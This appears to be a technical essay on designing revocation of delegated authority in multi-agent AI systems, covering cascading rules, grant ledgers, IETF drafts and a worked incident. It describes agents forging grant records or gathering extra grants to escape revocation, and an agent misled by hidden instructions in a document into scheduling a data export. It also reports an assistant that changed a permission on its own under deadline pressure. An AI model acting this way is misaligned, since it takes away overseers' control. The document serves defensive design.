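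Neither of them reverses what E has already done. In an experiment in *Matoi* (2026), an agent had permission to post two comments, and the experimenters revoked that permission after the first. In both runs, the system refused the second comment and the first stayed posted. This leaves work half done, which can be worse than finishing it or never starting, for instance if the two steps are withdrawing money from one account and depositing it in another.

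Undoing an effect is a new action that needs its own permission, and the revocation may have just removed that permission from the only agent that knows what to undo. O should therefore assign the clean-up, with a separate grant, to a person or to an agent whose authority has not been revoked.

Sometimes nobody knows whether there is anything to undo. In *Permission to Retry* (2026), Marla and Bhatnagar, who work at the agent-platform developer Arya.ai, study agents that resume an action after an interruption, when their authority may have changed and the action may already have gone through. They treat permission to send a request separately from permission to find out what happened to an earlier one. For example, O could withdraw A's permission to change records but let a trusted agent look up the outcome of A's last request. How much that agent can learn depends on the service. *Rethinking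 Access Control for AI Agents* recommends planning recovery around whether each service can cancel a request, prevent duplicates and report outcomes.

### How an operator can tell that a revocation is finished

Suppose O revokes A's permission under weak cascading, so that A and E should lose access to the customer database while B, C and D keep it. Before starting, O needs a list of every gateway in front of the database, because a list compiled afterwards from the gateways that responded will omit any that did not.

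O then needs a receipt from each gateway on the list, confirming that it now refuses both A and E. A harmless test call with each revoked credential is a useful extra check, because a receipt could be wrong. This brings the revocation to C4.

For C5, O has to check the database's own log for activity under A's or E's credentials. The log has to include reads, because the forbidden effect in this example is a read, which changes no rows. The gateways' logs are not enough, since a faulty gateway might not record what it let through. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar standard for any claim that a log is complete. Under that standard, someone has to compare the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. Even then, an action that bypassed every recorded path would go unnoticed.

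The observation period should be longer than the longest time that accepted work can wait before it runs. If A scheduled an export for midnight, it could still run even if the log shows no activity at six in the evening. O can keep watching until after midnight, or find the export and cancel it. O should also confirm that any work C was doing for A has either stopped or been deliberately moved to B's authority.

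Liu, Yu and Zhang built a monitor that applies these rules. It fixes the gateways, calls and period in advance, and does not close the period early. A forbidden call that gets through still counts as a violation even if a receipt arrives later. They compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight cases they had designed, and the revocation was complete in only one. A rule that accepted storage by the receiver as proof of completion classified all eight as complete. A rule that accepted receipts from every gateway was wrong about five, and the monitor was right about all eight. The monitor still depends on the accuracy of the records it receives, and its verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator registered.

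A finished revocation can also fail when a server restarts or joins later with old permissions. In Santos-Grueiro's Kafka tests, a server that rejoined without his fix let a forbidden write through in all ten trials. Each gateway should therefore load the current revocations before it accepts any calls. If E will never return, O should also remove it from every access list and transfer or close whatever it owns, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls de-provisioning.

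If one gateway never returns a receipt, O should treat the revocation as unfinished, even if the log shows no new activity. O can then cut that gateway's connection to the database, which stops A and E from reaching the database through it but also interrupts everyone else who uses that gateway.

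## Keeping revocation enforceable when agents administer the grant records

An operator with a receipt from every gateway knows that the gateways are following the grant records. This is little comfort if an agent wrote the records. Large systems have a reason to let agents do so, since every new subagent needs an entry and people cannot make them all by hand. The trouble with this arrangement fits into a short argument:

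1. Revoking an agent's authority works only if someone other than that agent can order it, the grant records are complete, and the gateways obey the records.
2. An agent that writes the grant records can defeat the first two conditions.
3. So nobody can reliably revoke the authority of an agent that writes the grant records.

The conclusion is right about an agent that can write anything, but too strong for an agent with narrower powers. The condition about completeness also needs correcting.

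### Testing the premises

The first condition also applies to authority that expires. Expiry doesn't require an order from anyone, but someone has to decide whether to renew the authority, and if A can write its own renewals, the expiry date doesn't help O.

An agent that can write to the grant records can easily stop everyone else from deciding whether a grant is revoked. Suppose the system lets only the grantor revoke a grant. If A changes E's entry to name B as the grantor, O's revocation of A no longer removes E, and B doesn't know that it is now responsible for E. An entry may also determine where the system looks for revocations. *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML* (Rissanen and Seitz, 2008) rejects designs in which an access policy contains the address of its own revocation list, because whoever issued the policy would then control its revocation.

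O needs the records to be accurate, but they don't have to be complete. If the gateways refuse every agent that has no entry, a missing entry cuts off its recipient and gives nobody extra authority. A false entry is more dangerous, and complete records can still contain one. The table shows what A could do in the customer-database example if it had unrestricted write access to the records.

| What A changes in the records | Result when O revokes A under weak cascading |
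|---|---|
| Adds a false grant from B to A | A and E keep their authority |
| Names B as E's grantor | E keeps its authority |
| Deletes B's grant to C | C and D wrongly lose their authority |
| Restores O's grant to A afterwards | A regains its authority |

Obedient gateways don't help here. The more exactly they follow the records, the more a false entry is worth.

The second premise depends on what the agent can write. System R's users could add entries only through the database, which checked and wrote each one, so an ordinary user could not have made any of the changes in the table.

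An agent can try something like this without any hostile purpose. A guest column in Biometric Update, *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant then tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to. The column doesn't report whether the attempt succeeded. The account is evidence that ordinary time pressure can prompt such an attempt, but it is one developer's recollection, so it can't show how often this happens.

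### Extra grants that protect an agent from revocation

A can make itself hard to remove without adding any false entries to the records. Suppose B grants A permission to read the database before O revokes its own grant to A. B's grant is genuine, even if A misled B to get it. Under weak cascading, A keeps its authority because a chain of grants still runs from O through B to A.

O's strong cascading revocation removes A anyway, because B depends on O. How much else it removes depends on whether the system follows Hagström and colleagues' version of the rule or Cramer and Casini's narrower one.

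| Rule, when O revokes A | No extra grants | B has also granted to A | B has also granted to A and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cascading | A, E | nobody | nobody |
| Strong cascading, Cramer and Casini | A, E | A, E | A |
| Strong cascading, Hagström and colleagues | A, C, D, E | A, C, D, E | A, C, D, E |
| Subtree | A, C, D, E | A, C, D, E | A, C, D, E |

If B has granted authority only to A, the narrower strong rule works best, because it removes A and E without interrupting the billing work of C and D. It fails if A has also persuaded B to grant authority to E. E then keeps that authority, and A may keep getting customer records through it. O would have to revoke E by name, or use a broader rule and accept the interruption to C and D.

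A may not need B's help. C has its own chain through B, so it can pass the permission back to A without relying on the grant O is about to withdraw. A assigns C its reporting work, so A can probably influence C. E couldn't protect A this way, because E's authority comes only from A and ends when A's does. VERA would reject C's grant because its model doesn't allow loops, but B's direct grant to A creates no loop.

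Strong revocation overrides only grantors who depend on the revoker. If a second operator, P, has also given A the permission, O cannot remove P's grant. This is appropriate when P made its own decision, but it is a serious gap if A can register a new root and use it to grant itself the permission.

Sparing independent grants is therefore safe only if agents cannot create the independence themselves. O cannot tell from the grant graph whether they did, because the graph records that B made a grant but not why. O can reduce the risk by requiring outside approval whenever an agent that already holds a permission receives it again from someone else. This would delay a legitimate second grant, such as B's to C, but only once. If O suspects A from a particular date, O can also disregard grants that other agents made to A or its subagents after that date.

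### Revocation as a means of disruption

Letting more agents revoke grants makes it easier to stop a bad agent, but that agent may also have the power to revoke. Suppose a monitoring agent, M, may revoke any grant in the example. If M develops a fault and revokes O's grant to A, the cascade also stops some or all of the agents below A. In a larger system, one mistaken order near the top could stop hundreds of agents. The preprint *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) reports that weak checks on the authority to terminate agents can let one agent disable another.

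An agent's wrongful revocations can remain in effect after it loses the power to make them. Cramer and Casini give the example of an owner who lets one user override other people's grants. That user deletes a second user's permission, and the owner then realises the mistake and withdraws the power. The second user still has no permission, because the deletion left nothing to restore. Cramer and Casini would instead record the override as a denial that holds only while its issuer has the power to make it. Withdrawing an agent's override power would then also let the agents it wrongly blocked work again.

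Removing M can also restore access to agents that M was right to block. If M correctly suspended A on Monday and became faulty on Tuesday, A regains access as soon as O removes M. Before removing M, O should reissue the denials it wants to keep.

Two agents with this power can also use it on each other. Each revocation is then valid only if the other is not, and the definitions don't determine which one holds. Cramer and Casini handle such circular cases by withholding the permission from everyone directly affected until someone resolves the conflict. This is a cautious approach for permission to read records, but applied to monitoring it could leave the system with no monitors, so O needs a power to revoke that no agent can remove.

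Unwanted grants can be disruptive too. In an example from Barka and Sandhu, a user creates files and delegates them to someone else, whose storage quota then runs out. They distinguish delegation that the recipient must accept from delegation that the grantor alone decides. Requiring acceptance would protect agents from unwanted grants, including those that would expose them to a strong revocation, if the agents don't accept every offer automatically.

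### Who may revoke a grant

In role-based models, grant-dependent revocation lets only the grantor withdraw a grant, while grant-independent revocation lets any member of the role under which the grant was made withdraw it. According to Barka and Sandhu, removing a badly behaved recipient can take a long time under the first rule, whereas the second lets any member act quickly but risks friction with the other members.

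The grant-dependent rule is riskier with agents because an attacker who controls A also controls the only party that may revoke E's permission directly. O can still remove E's permission by revoking A's and cascading the revocation, but O cannot stop E while keeping A active so it can watch A.

A grant-independent rule needs careful wording. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues say it covers members of the sponsoring role, but their formal rule requires only that the revoker and the grantor share some role. If a company gives all its agents a general role, such as "staff agent", and enables the rule for them, every agent could revoke any grant that another agent made.

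Rissanen and Seitz allow only those who can issue a policy to revoke it, so a former administrator cannot revoke any policies, even those it issued. An agent that has lost its authority therefore cannot retaliate by withdrawing the grants it made.

Their rule also lets each administrator revoke only the permissions it could have granted. In their example, a single policy gives the engineering department access to a printer and a web page, and a printer administrator revokes it. The engineers lose the printer but keep the web page, because the printer administrator could not have granted access to the page. A faulty monitor could therefore do damage only within the permissions it was entitled to grant.

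Rissanen and Seitz consider extending the power to revoke to policies further down the chain, which the administrator could have supported only indirectly. They show that this extension makes checking a request NP-complete, and they expect implementers to leave it out. The administrator can still revoke a policy higher in the chain and let the revocation cascade, but that also revokes everything else that depends on that policy.

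### Who may write a grant

An agent can manage a permission without holding it. Barka and Sandhu note that someone who delegates on another person's behalf can usually choose anyone except themselves. Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, in *Constrained Delegation*, apply the idea to whole chains. In their example, one organisation hires another to decide who may read its documents. The contractor's staff may share the task among themselves, but every chain has to end with a member of the organisation that owns the documents. A simplified version of the pattern is

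$$M\,M^{*}\,R,$$

where $M$ is a manager, $M^{*}$ is any number of further managers (possibly none), and $R$ is a reader.

Each time a manager passes on authority, a central server confirms that the manager fits the first position in the pattern and then removes that position. The manager may narrow what remains, for example by limiting the readers to one department, but cannot widen it.

This stops managers from reading the documents only if no manager is also a reader. An agent that manages permissions can easily get around the rule if it can also start a subagent and register it as a reader. Bandmann and colleagues identify a similar weakness in systems that attach permissions to cryptographic keys, where a manager can obtain another key and grant the permission to it. Someone other than the managing agent should therefore decide who counts as a reader.

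The table compares the main ways to divide these powers.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the grantor may revoke | Disruption by other agents | A compromised grantor that refuses to act | Long if the grantor is slow |
| Any authorised administrator may revoke | Dependence on one grantor | Disruption by a faulty administrator | Short |
| Agents propose grants and an external ledger commits them | False or altered entries | Genuine grants that an agent made under bad influence | Every grant waits for the ledger, and some wait for a person |
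| Agents may narrow authority but not widen it | Subagents with more authority than their grantor | Extra grantors and duplicated budgets | None for narrowing if agents can do it locally |
| Append-only signed log | Unnoticed deletions | False entries with valid signatures | Little for each entry, but someone has to check the log |

A rule that allows only narrowing does not prevent the extra grants described above. B's grant gives A nothing that B lacks, so the rule permits it, and A still becomes harder to remove. Withdrawing another agent's permission could also count as narrowing, so the system has to restrict revocation separately.

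Each entry in an append-only log usually contains a hash of the previous entry, a short value computed from that entry's contents, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But an agent that controls the entire log can recompute the links. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, a 2026 preprint, Zhu and Wang describe one test of their own prototype in which they altered 28 recorded histories and recomputed the surrounding hashes. A separate checking program still rejected all 28 because their contents broke the system's rules, for instance by exceeding a budget. A false history that followed the rules would presumably pass. To detect one, O needs a copy of the log, or at least its latest hash, stored where the agents cannot change it.

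Of the options in the table, the strongest protection comes from having an external party commit the grants. In the design that Biometric Update recommends, the assistant can only submit a request. A separate service holds the credential for changing permissions. It takes the account, dashboard and level of access from the approved request, so the assistant cannot alter them, and it checks that the person is still eligible. An approval gives no protection if the assistant can click the button itself, so risky changes need a confirmation that the assistant cannot produce, such as a fingerprint.

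This design still has the delay that led the assistant to go around the process, since an employee with a deadline has to wait for an absent owner or a backup approver. O could let the ledger approve routine narrowing automatically and require a person's approval only for wider permissions and second grants. Most subagents would then not have to wait, but O would have to define "routine" before the agents start work.

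### Agents that create their own successors

Some agents can edit their own code. Such an agent might replace itself with a new version, run several versions at once, or return to an old one. Each change raises the question of what authority the next version should have.

Zhu and Wang show why checking each version separately is inadequate. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and creates two successors that each inherit the full budget. Neither exceeds the original limit, but together they can spend 200. Similarly, if one successor is allowed to read confidential data and the other is allowed to send messages outside the company, together they may be able to leak data that neither could leak alone.

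In their protocol, an external ledger divides whatever the old version has left. If the original budget is $b$ and the old version has spent $d$, the successors' budgets have to satisfy

$$b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_n \le b - d.$$

An agent that has spent 25 of its 100 units can therefore leave its successors a total of 75. The ledger retires the old version and activates the new ones in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both generations active, or neither. Zhu and Wang interrupted a one-for-one replacement at 16 points, and the prototype always recovered with exactly one active version.

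Preparing a replacement can interrupt the old version's work. Once the ledger has reserved the remaining budget for the replacement, the prototype refuses new actions by the old version so that the two cannot spend the same units. The prototype has no timer for releasing reservations, so a deployment would need a way to handle those that agents abandon.

Restoring an old version of an agent must not restore authority that someone has revoked. If a system identifies agents by their code, the restored version would match its old grant exactly and could regain that authority. Zhu and Wang add a fresh serial number to each version's identity, so restored code counts as a new version. It needs new approval and can receive only what its immediate predecessor has left. If earlier versions have spent 90 of 100 units, the restored one can spend at most 10.

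Each version's record also lists all its ancestors. After O revokes a version, the gateways refuse every version descended from it, even one that was offline at the time, so a revoked agent stays revoked when it is restored.

These rules can cause delay at a bad moment. Operators often restore an old version because the new one has failed, and the old version's earlier approval no longer counts. They could probably reduce the delay by having a fallback version approved each time they deploy a new one.

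The approval has to come from a party the proposing agent doesn't control. The ledger looks up who controls each approver, so if A starts three reviewing agents and all of them approve its successor, none of the approvals counts. O could apply the same test to extra grants and ignore any from agents A controls. This would not exclude a grant from B, which A has persuaded but doesn't control. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their test uses declared control and cannot detect hidden coordination.

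The protocol also prevents A from inventing a root. A new root must have an issuer that the proposer doesn't control, and the ledger accepts the new root only when no version under the old root is active. Deleting or renaming the old ancestors in a record does not make the authority new.

Zhu and Wang tested these rules on 32 cases of their own design, 14 that the system should allow and 18 that it should refuse. The prototype decided all 32 correctly. A simpler rule that checked each successor's limits separately got 29 right, and one that revoked only along chains of delegation got 23. The cases target known gaps, so the scores show which changes the simpler rules miss but not how often those changes occur.

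They also connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents. In both, the ledger accepted a new version of the agent and refused the old version's next action, although in one system they had scripted the code change themselves. The model gives every version exactly one parent, so it doesn't cover an agent like C, whose authority comes from two grantors.

### What has to stay outside the agents' reach

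All of these guarantees assume that the agents cannot change the ledger, the registry of who controls whom, or the gateways, and that every protected action passes through a gateway. Zhu and Wang state these assumptions, but their prototype cannot show that a real system would meet them. The prototype does not check who is sending a command or verify signatures, so a deployment would have to add both.

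The assumptions are hardest to meet when agents write software and run servers. O might keep the ledger in a separate service while A holds a credential for deploying updates to that service, or for restoring its database from a backup. A could then change the records without asking for a grant. O therefore has to check who can replace the ledger's software, restore its data or use its signing keys, as well as who may write to it.

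Keeping the ledger separate makes everyone depend on it. Zhu and Wang require the system to refuse an action when it lacks current information. An outage therefore cannot give an agent extra authority, but it can stop all the agents' protected work. Running several copies of the ledger would reduce that risk, provided they all record grants and revocations in the same order.

If O appoints an agent to administer the ledger, O must be able to revoke that agent's authority too. A second agent could supervise the first, but then someone must be able to revoke the second. The chain of supervisors has to end with a person or with a fixed program that no agent can alter. The order to revoke also has to reach the gateways by a route that no agent controls.

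## Working through a choice for one deployment

An operator who wants to apply these rules has no finished standard to adopt. Most of the current proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An individual draft has no formal standing, even when its first page gives "standards track" as the intended status. The proposals are still worth comparing because a product built on one of them comes with that proposal's revocation rule.

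### What the current proposals can express

The AIAM-1 specification comes closest to weak cascading revocation. The AEGIS Initiative published version 0.1 in April 2026 as the company's own draft, not an IETF document. Under AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), when an agent loses its authority, everything derived from that authority ends too, however long the chain, while grants from other sources stay. In the customer-database example, if O revoked A, that would remove E but leave B's grant to C in place.

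The result for D is less clear. AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026) requires a grantor to record details such as the recipient, purpose and expiry date, but not which earlier grant the new one relies on. C's grant to D could therefore rely on A's grant or on B's, and two implementers could reach opposite results for D.

The two chapters also conflict. The chapter on delegation lets a grantor exempt a grant from cascading when making it, provided the grantor gives a reason and the organisation's policy allows the exemption. The chapter on revocation forbids a subagent to hold authority from a source that has lost it. An operator should ask a vendor which chapter its product follows. The exemption is a poor idea in any case, because the grantor must choose it before anyone knows why a future revocation will happen. If A exempts E so that E keeps its authority when A is reassigned,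 E also keeps it when A is compromised.

The Agent Passport System draft by Pidlisnyi also lets C keep B's grant when A's ends. If C is working under A's grant at the time, it can switch to B's only if someone has authorized the switch, and the service has to report which chain C left. This would make it harder for C to quietly finish A's job with B's authority. But Pidlisnyi leaves open what counts as authorization, and a product can meet the draft's core requirements without following this rule.

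In the same draft, only the party that made a grant may revoke it, so O could not revoke A's grant to E without revoking A. O could still block E from outside the chain, which Pidlisnyi calls an external restriction.

Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, makes the cascade depend on the reason for revoking.

| Reason for revoking an agent | What happens to its subagents |
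|---|---|
| It broke, or was about to break, a basic prohibition | All stop |
| It tried to act outside its permission | All stop |
| It reached its limit on irreversible actions | All stop |
| It stopped responding | Those that respond continue while the system checks their authority |
| Scheduled rotation | All continue |
| Operator's order | The operator chooses |
| Deadlock with other agents | Every agent in the deadlock pauses |

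This is the most useful idea in any of the proposals, but the second row is risky. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could send a message that persuades A to try one forbidden action, and everything below A would stop even if the system blocked the action. Implementers will also need the previous version of the draft, because many sections of the current one only refer back to it.

WIMSE is an IETF working group on identity for software. It has adopted one document about agents, according to Pidlisnyi, and the other drafts with "wimse" in their file names are individual submissions. One of these, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), describes a design in which each token contains a hash of its parent token, so nobody can attach it to a different parent. O therefore could not take over A's grant to E and would have to issue a new one. Services can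 check a chain against a stored list of revoked tokens without contacting the issuer, but they may accept a revoked token until they fetch the next list. Asor's main defence against this is to make the tokens at the end of a chain expire within seconds or minutes.

OAuth's ordinary revocation endpoint, which Asor allows as an option, cancels a token at the request of the program that holds it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a much broader method, in which a security tool could ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. If the agents' tokens named O as the user, this would stop A, B and every agent below them. That would suit the theft of O's own account, but it is far broader than needed to remove A. The draft expired in August 2026.

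*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, an individual draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta (2026), proposes recording every delegation inside the token. According to Pidlisnyi's summary, each service must confirm that the root's authorization is still valid whenever an agent uses the token. That version was due to expire in September. *PEDIGREE* (Rampalli, 2026), another individual draft, is due to expire on 27 October.

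| Proposal | Standing in October 2026 | What ends when O revokes A | B's grant to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Company draft, version 0.1 | Everything derived from A's authority, perhaps with exemptions | Stays |
| Pidlisnyi | Individual draft, valid until April 2027 | Every chain through A | Stays, but C may not switch to it without authorization |
| Sato | Individual draft, valid until 30 December 2026 | Depends on the reason | Should stay, since it is outside A's tree |
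| Asor | Individual draft, valid until February 2027 | Every chain through A, once services have the new list | Stays |
| Parecki | Expired individual draft | Every token issued for O | Ends |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, raised the problem of revoking authority along a chain of tokens. The current text of all five is newer than the paper, but they have not settled that problem. An operator can still use parts of several of them.

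### A company with three permissions to protect

Suppose the company in the customer-database example also lets its agents pay refunds. The company and its figures are hypothetical. A prepares reports and finds customers the company has overcharged, while B answers billing questions. Both use C to look up accounts and pay refunds, and C passes each refund to D, which submits it to the bank. E lays out A's reports.

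The agents hold three permissions:

- **Reading customer records** follows every recorded arrow in the original grant graph.
- **Paying refunds** goes from O to A and B, from both of them to C, and from C to D.
- **Creating grants** goes from O to A and B, and from both of them to C.

The company keeps its grant records in a ledger that the agents cannot edit. The company deals with F first, because no revocation rule applies to it. It replaces the old tokens with ones that work only with the holder's private key, as Asor requires. The next morning, the database log shows refused calls from a program that has E's token but not E's key. A developer had copied the token into a translation tool. The company registers the tool as F, and A gives it a grant of its own. This check would have missed F if the developer had copied E's key too.

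The company then chooses these settings:

| | Read customer records | Pay refunds | Create grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Weak cascading | Weak cascading | Weak cascading; existing read and payment grants stay |
| Emergency rule | Suspend under weak cascading, then test shared agents against a cost threshold | The same, but also stop any agent that can no longer read records | Suspend the whole subtree, and every grant it has made since the suspected date |
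| Token lifetime | 120 seconds | 30 seconds, with a ledger check before each payment | No token; the ledger checks each request |
| Who may revoke | The grantor, O or the security duty officer | O or the duty officer | O or the duty officer |
| Proof of completion | Gateway receipts, and a database log with no forbidden reads until after the last scheduled job | Gateway receipts, and a known outcome for every refund already submitted | A ledger entry that blocks later grants, and a decision on each earlier one |

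For reading, weak cascading suits the most common event, A finishing a report. E and F lose access, and C can still answer billing questions for B.

The company sets the token lifetime so that at most 250 records are exposed after a revocation. The database accepts at most two calls a second for each token, and each call returns one record. A revocation can take five seconds to reach the token server, so the token can last $250/2 - 5 = 120$ seconds.

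**Paying refunds.** Each payment grant lasts an hour and allows up to $50 per refund and $400 in total. Under a useful rule in Pidlisnyi's draft, the total covers the grantee and everyone below it, so B cannot turn $400 into $800 by dividing the work between two subagents. The rule needs a single ledger that reserves the money against every grant in the chain before a payment goes out. The rule doesn't combine spending across separate chains, so C could still spend $400 under A's grant and another $400 under B's.

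The payment service checks the ledger immediately before each refund, as Sato requires for irreversible actions. If the ledger doesn't respond, the service refuses the refund. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, recommend refusing by default even during network failures. The short token lifetime limits the damage if a server skips the check. The service accepts one payment every ten seconds for each token, so with a 30-second token and a five-second delay, a revoked agent could make at most four payments, or $200.

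Bucci and Lu also advise deciding in advance what happens to an action that is under way when a revocation arrives. The company chooses to let a refund go through if the bank has already accepted it, and to recheck every refund still in D's queue.

**Creating grants.** To create a grant, an agent sends a request to the ledger, which checks the agent's current authority each time. Agents hold no token for this permission. Each agent also has a limit on how many levels of grants may follow below it, modelled on Sato's limit for starting new subagents. The limit is two for A and B, one for C, and zero for D, E and F.

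If O withdraws only this permission from A, C keeps it through B. E and F can also keep reading, because A still holds the read permission that their grants depend on. In an emergency, the company suspends the ability of A and everyone below it to create grants, along with the grants they have made since the suspected date.

The central ledger solves a problem that Pidlisnyi's draft leaves open. The draft forbids anyone to declare a cascade complete without explaining how they know they found every dependent grant and what stopped anyone from adding another, but it doesn't provide an acceptable explanation. The ledger puts all grants and revocations in one sequence and rejects any new grant that depends on a revoked one, so the company can list every recorded grant that a revocation affects. It couldn't do this if agents narrowed their own tokens without contacting the ledger.

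**Stopping and restarting.** AEGIS warns that an attacker could use an emergency stop against legitimate agents, and recommends that a senior person confirm the stop. But it also forbids any delay in activating the stop, which conflicts with waiting for confirmation. The company compromises by letting one person, or a monitoring agent, suspend any agent immediately, but requiring two people to lift a suspension.

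Suspension comes first because both AEGIS and Pidlisnyi treat revocation as permanent. In Pidlisnyi's draft, even a signed statement that a revocation was a mistake doesn't restore any authority.

### When to cut off a shared agent

After A is compromised, weak cascading leaves C running on B's grant. The company has to weigh the risk that A has misled C against the legitimate work that would go undone if C were stopped.

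Let $p$ be the probability that C's authority is tainted, meaning that C would now use it for the attacker. Let $L$ be the loss if C is tainted and stays active, and $D$ the cost of interrupting C if it is not. (Both are amounts of money here, so $D$ has nothing to do with agent D.) Leaving C active has an expected cost of $pL$. Interrupting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$, since stopping a tainted agent interrupts nothing worth keeping. The company should cut C off when

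$$pL > (1-p)D, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p > \frac{D}{L+D}.$$

Suppose an interruption costs $400 in staff time. If a tainted C could leak records and cause a loss of $40,000, the threshold is $400/40{,}400$, or about 1%. If the loss could be only $400, the threshold is 50%.

The threshold becomes $D/L$ if the interruption costs $400 whether or not C is tainted, for instance because staff have to take over the same billing queries. This is still 1% when the loss is $40,000, but when the loss is $400 it rises to 100% and interrupting C is never worthwhile.

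Nobody will know $p$ precisely, but this matters less when the threshold is low. The duty officer only has to judge whether the chance is above one in a hundred, and it probably is if C recently received instructions from a compromised agent. With a threshold of 50%, the officer would need real evidence about C. The threshold also shows why a spending limit is useful, since a company that caps C's refunds at $400 can reasonably investigate before it interrupts C's payments.

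The formula leaves out several things that could change the decision:

- **Correlated failures.** The document that misled A may also have misled B, so finding one tainted agent should raise the estimate for the others. Tainted agents can also do more damage together than separately. Stopping several agents at once may likewise cost more than the sum of the separate interruptions, because none is left to cover for the rest.
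- **Reversible suspension.** If stopping C for an hour costs $400, stopping it for ten minutes might cost about $67. The threshold falls to about 0.2%, assuming that C could leak the records within those ten minutes. The pause also gives staff time to improve their estimate of $p$.
- **Harms without a price.** A leaked address could help a violent former partner find a customer. The company should decide separately which risks of this kind always justify a suspension, because any dollar figure for them would be arbitrary.
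- **Deliberate false alarms.** An attacker who wants to stop the billing work could send C suspicious messages so that the company cuts it off.

### One afternoon with a compromised agent

At 14:00 the monitoring agent notices A requesting records of customers unrelated to its report. It suspends A, which also stops E and F. The duty officer finds that at 13:20 A had opened a supplier's document containing hidden instructions.

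A could have read as many as 4,800 records in those 40 minutes at two calls a second. After a revocation, it could read at most 250 more before its token expired, so slow detection exposed far more records here than slow revocation could have. Halving the token lifetime would make little difference. A daily limit on records read, or a faster alarm, would help much more.

C has received three requests from A since 13:20, and the duty officer estimates a 5% chance that C is tainted. This is above the 1% threshold for reading and below the 50% threshold for payments. Applying the two thresholds separately would let C pay refunds but not check who is owed one. The emergency rule for payments covers this case, so the duty officer suspends both permissions. D stops too, because all its authority comes through C, and staff take over the billing questions.

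The officer also finds in the ledger that A asked B at 13:40 for a second grant to read the database. The request was waiting for a person's approval because A already held that permission. The officer refuses it because B's grant would have let A keep its access after the revocation.

By 14:25 staff have read C's three requests. Two were ordinary, but the third had made C schedule an export of customer addresses for midnight. Staff cancel the export, clear C's working memory and restart it with only B's instructions. They now put the chance that C is tainted at 0.5%, which is below both thresholds. Two people lift the suspension of B's grants to C, and C and D resume the billing work.

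At 14:30 O permanently revokes A's three permissions. The cascade ends A's grants to C, E and F, and the company starts checking that it is complete:

1. The ledger shows at once that nobody can make another grant that depends on A's.
2. Every gateway returns a receipt, and test calls with the old tokens of A, E and F fail. Any read tokens the server issued just before it heard of the revocation have expired by 14:32:05.
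3. Staff watch the database log until after midnight, in case A had scheduled another export that they missed.
4. The bank reports the outcome of the last refund submitted before the suspension two days later. Only then does the company treat the revocation of the payment permission as finished.

The company still needs an agent to prepare reports. It creates one with a new identity and new grants, as AEGIS requires after a compromise, and the old identity stays revoked. E and F get new grants after staff have checked what A sent them.

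### Signs that a setting is wrong

The company can discover some mistakes from its logs before they matter in an emergency.

| Wrong choice | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Non-cascading revocation of a suspect agent | Its subagents keep reading records after it has stopped |
| Subtree revocation when a task ends | Billing questions fail whenever a report is finished |
| Weak cascading with no check on shared agents | C continues a job for A under B's grant |
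| Deleting a suspect agent's permission without a standing denial | The agent regains the permission from another grantor |
| Tokens that last too long | Calls continue for minutes after a revocation |
| Tokens that are too short | Many agents stop whenever the token server is briefly unavailable |
| Treating a delivered notice as proof of completion | A test call with a revoked token succeeds |
| Letting an agent write grants directly | The ledger contains a grant that nobody requested or approved |
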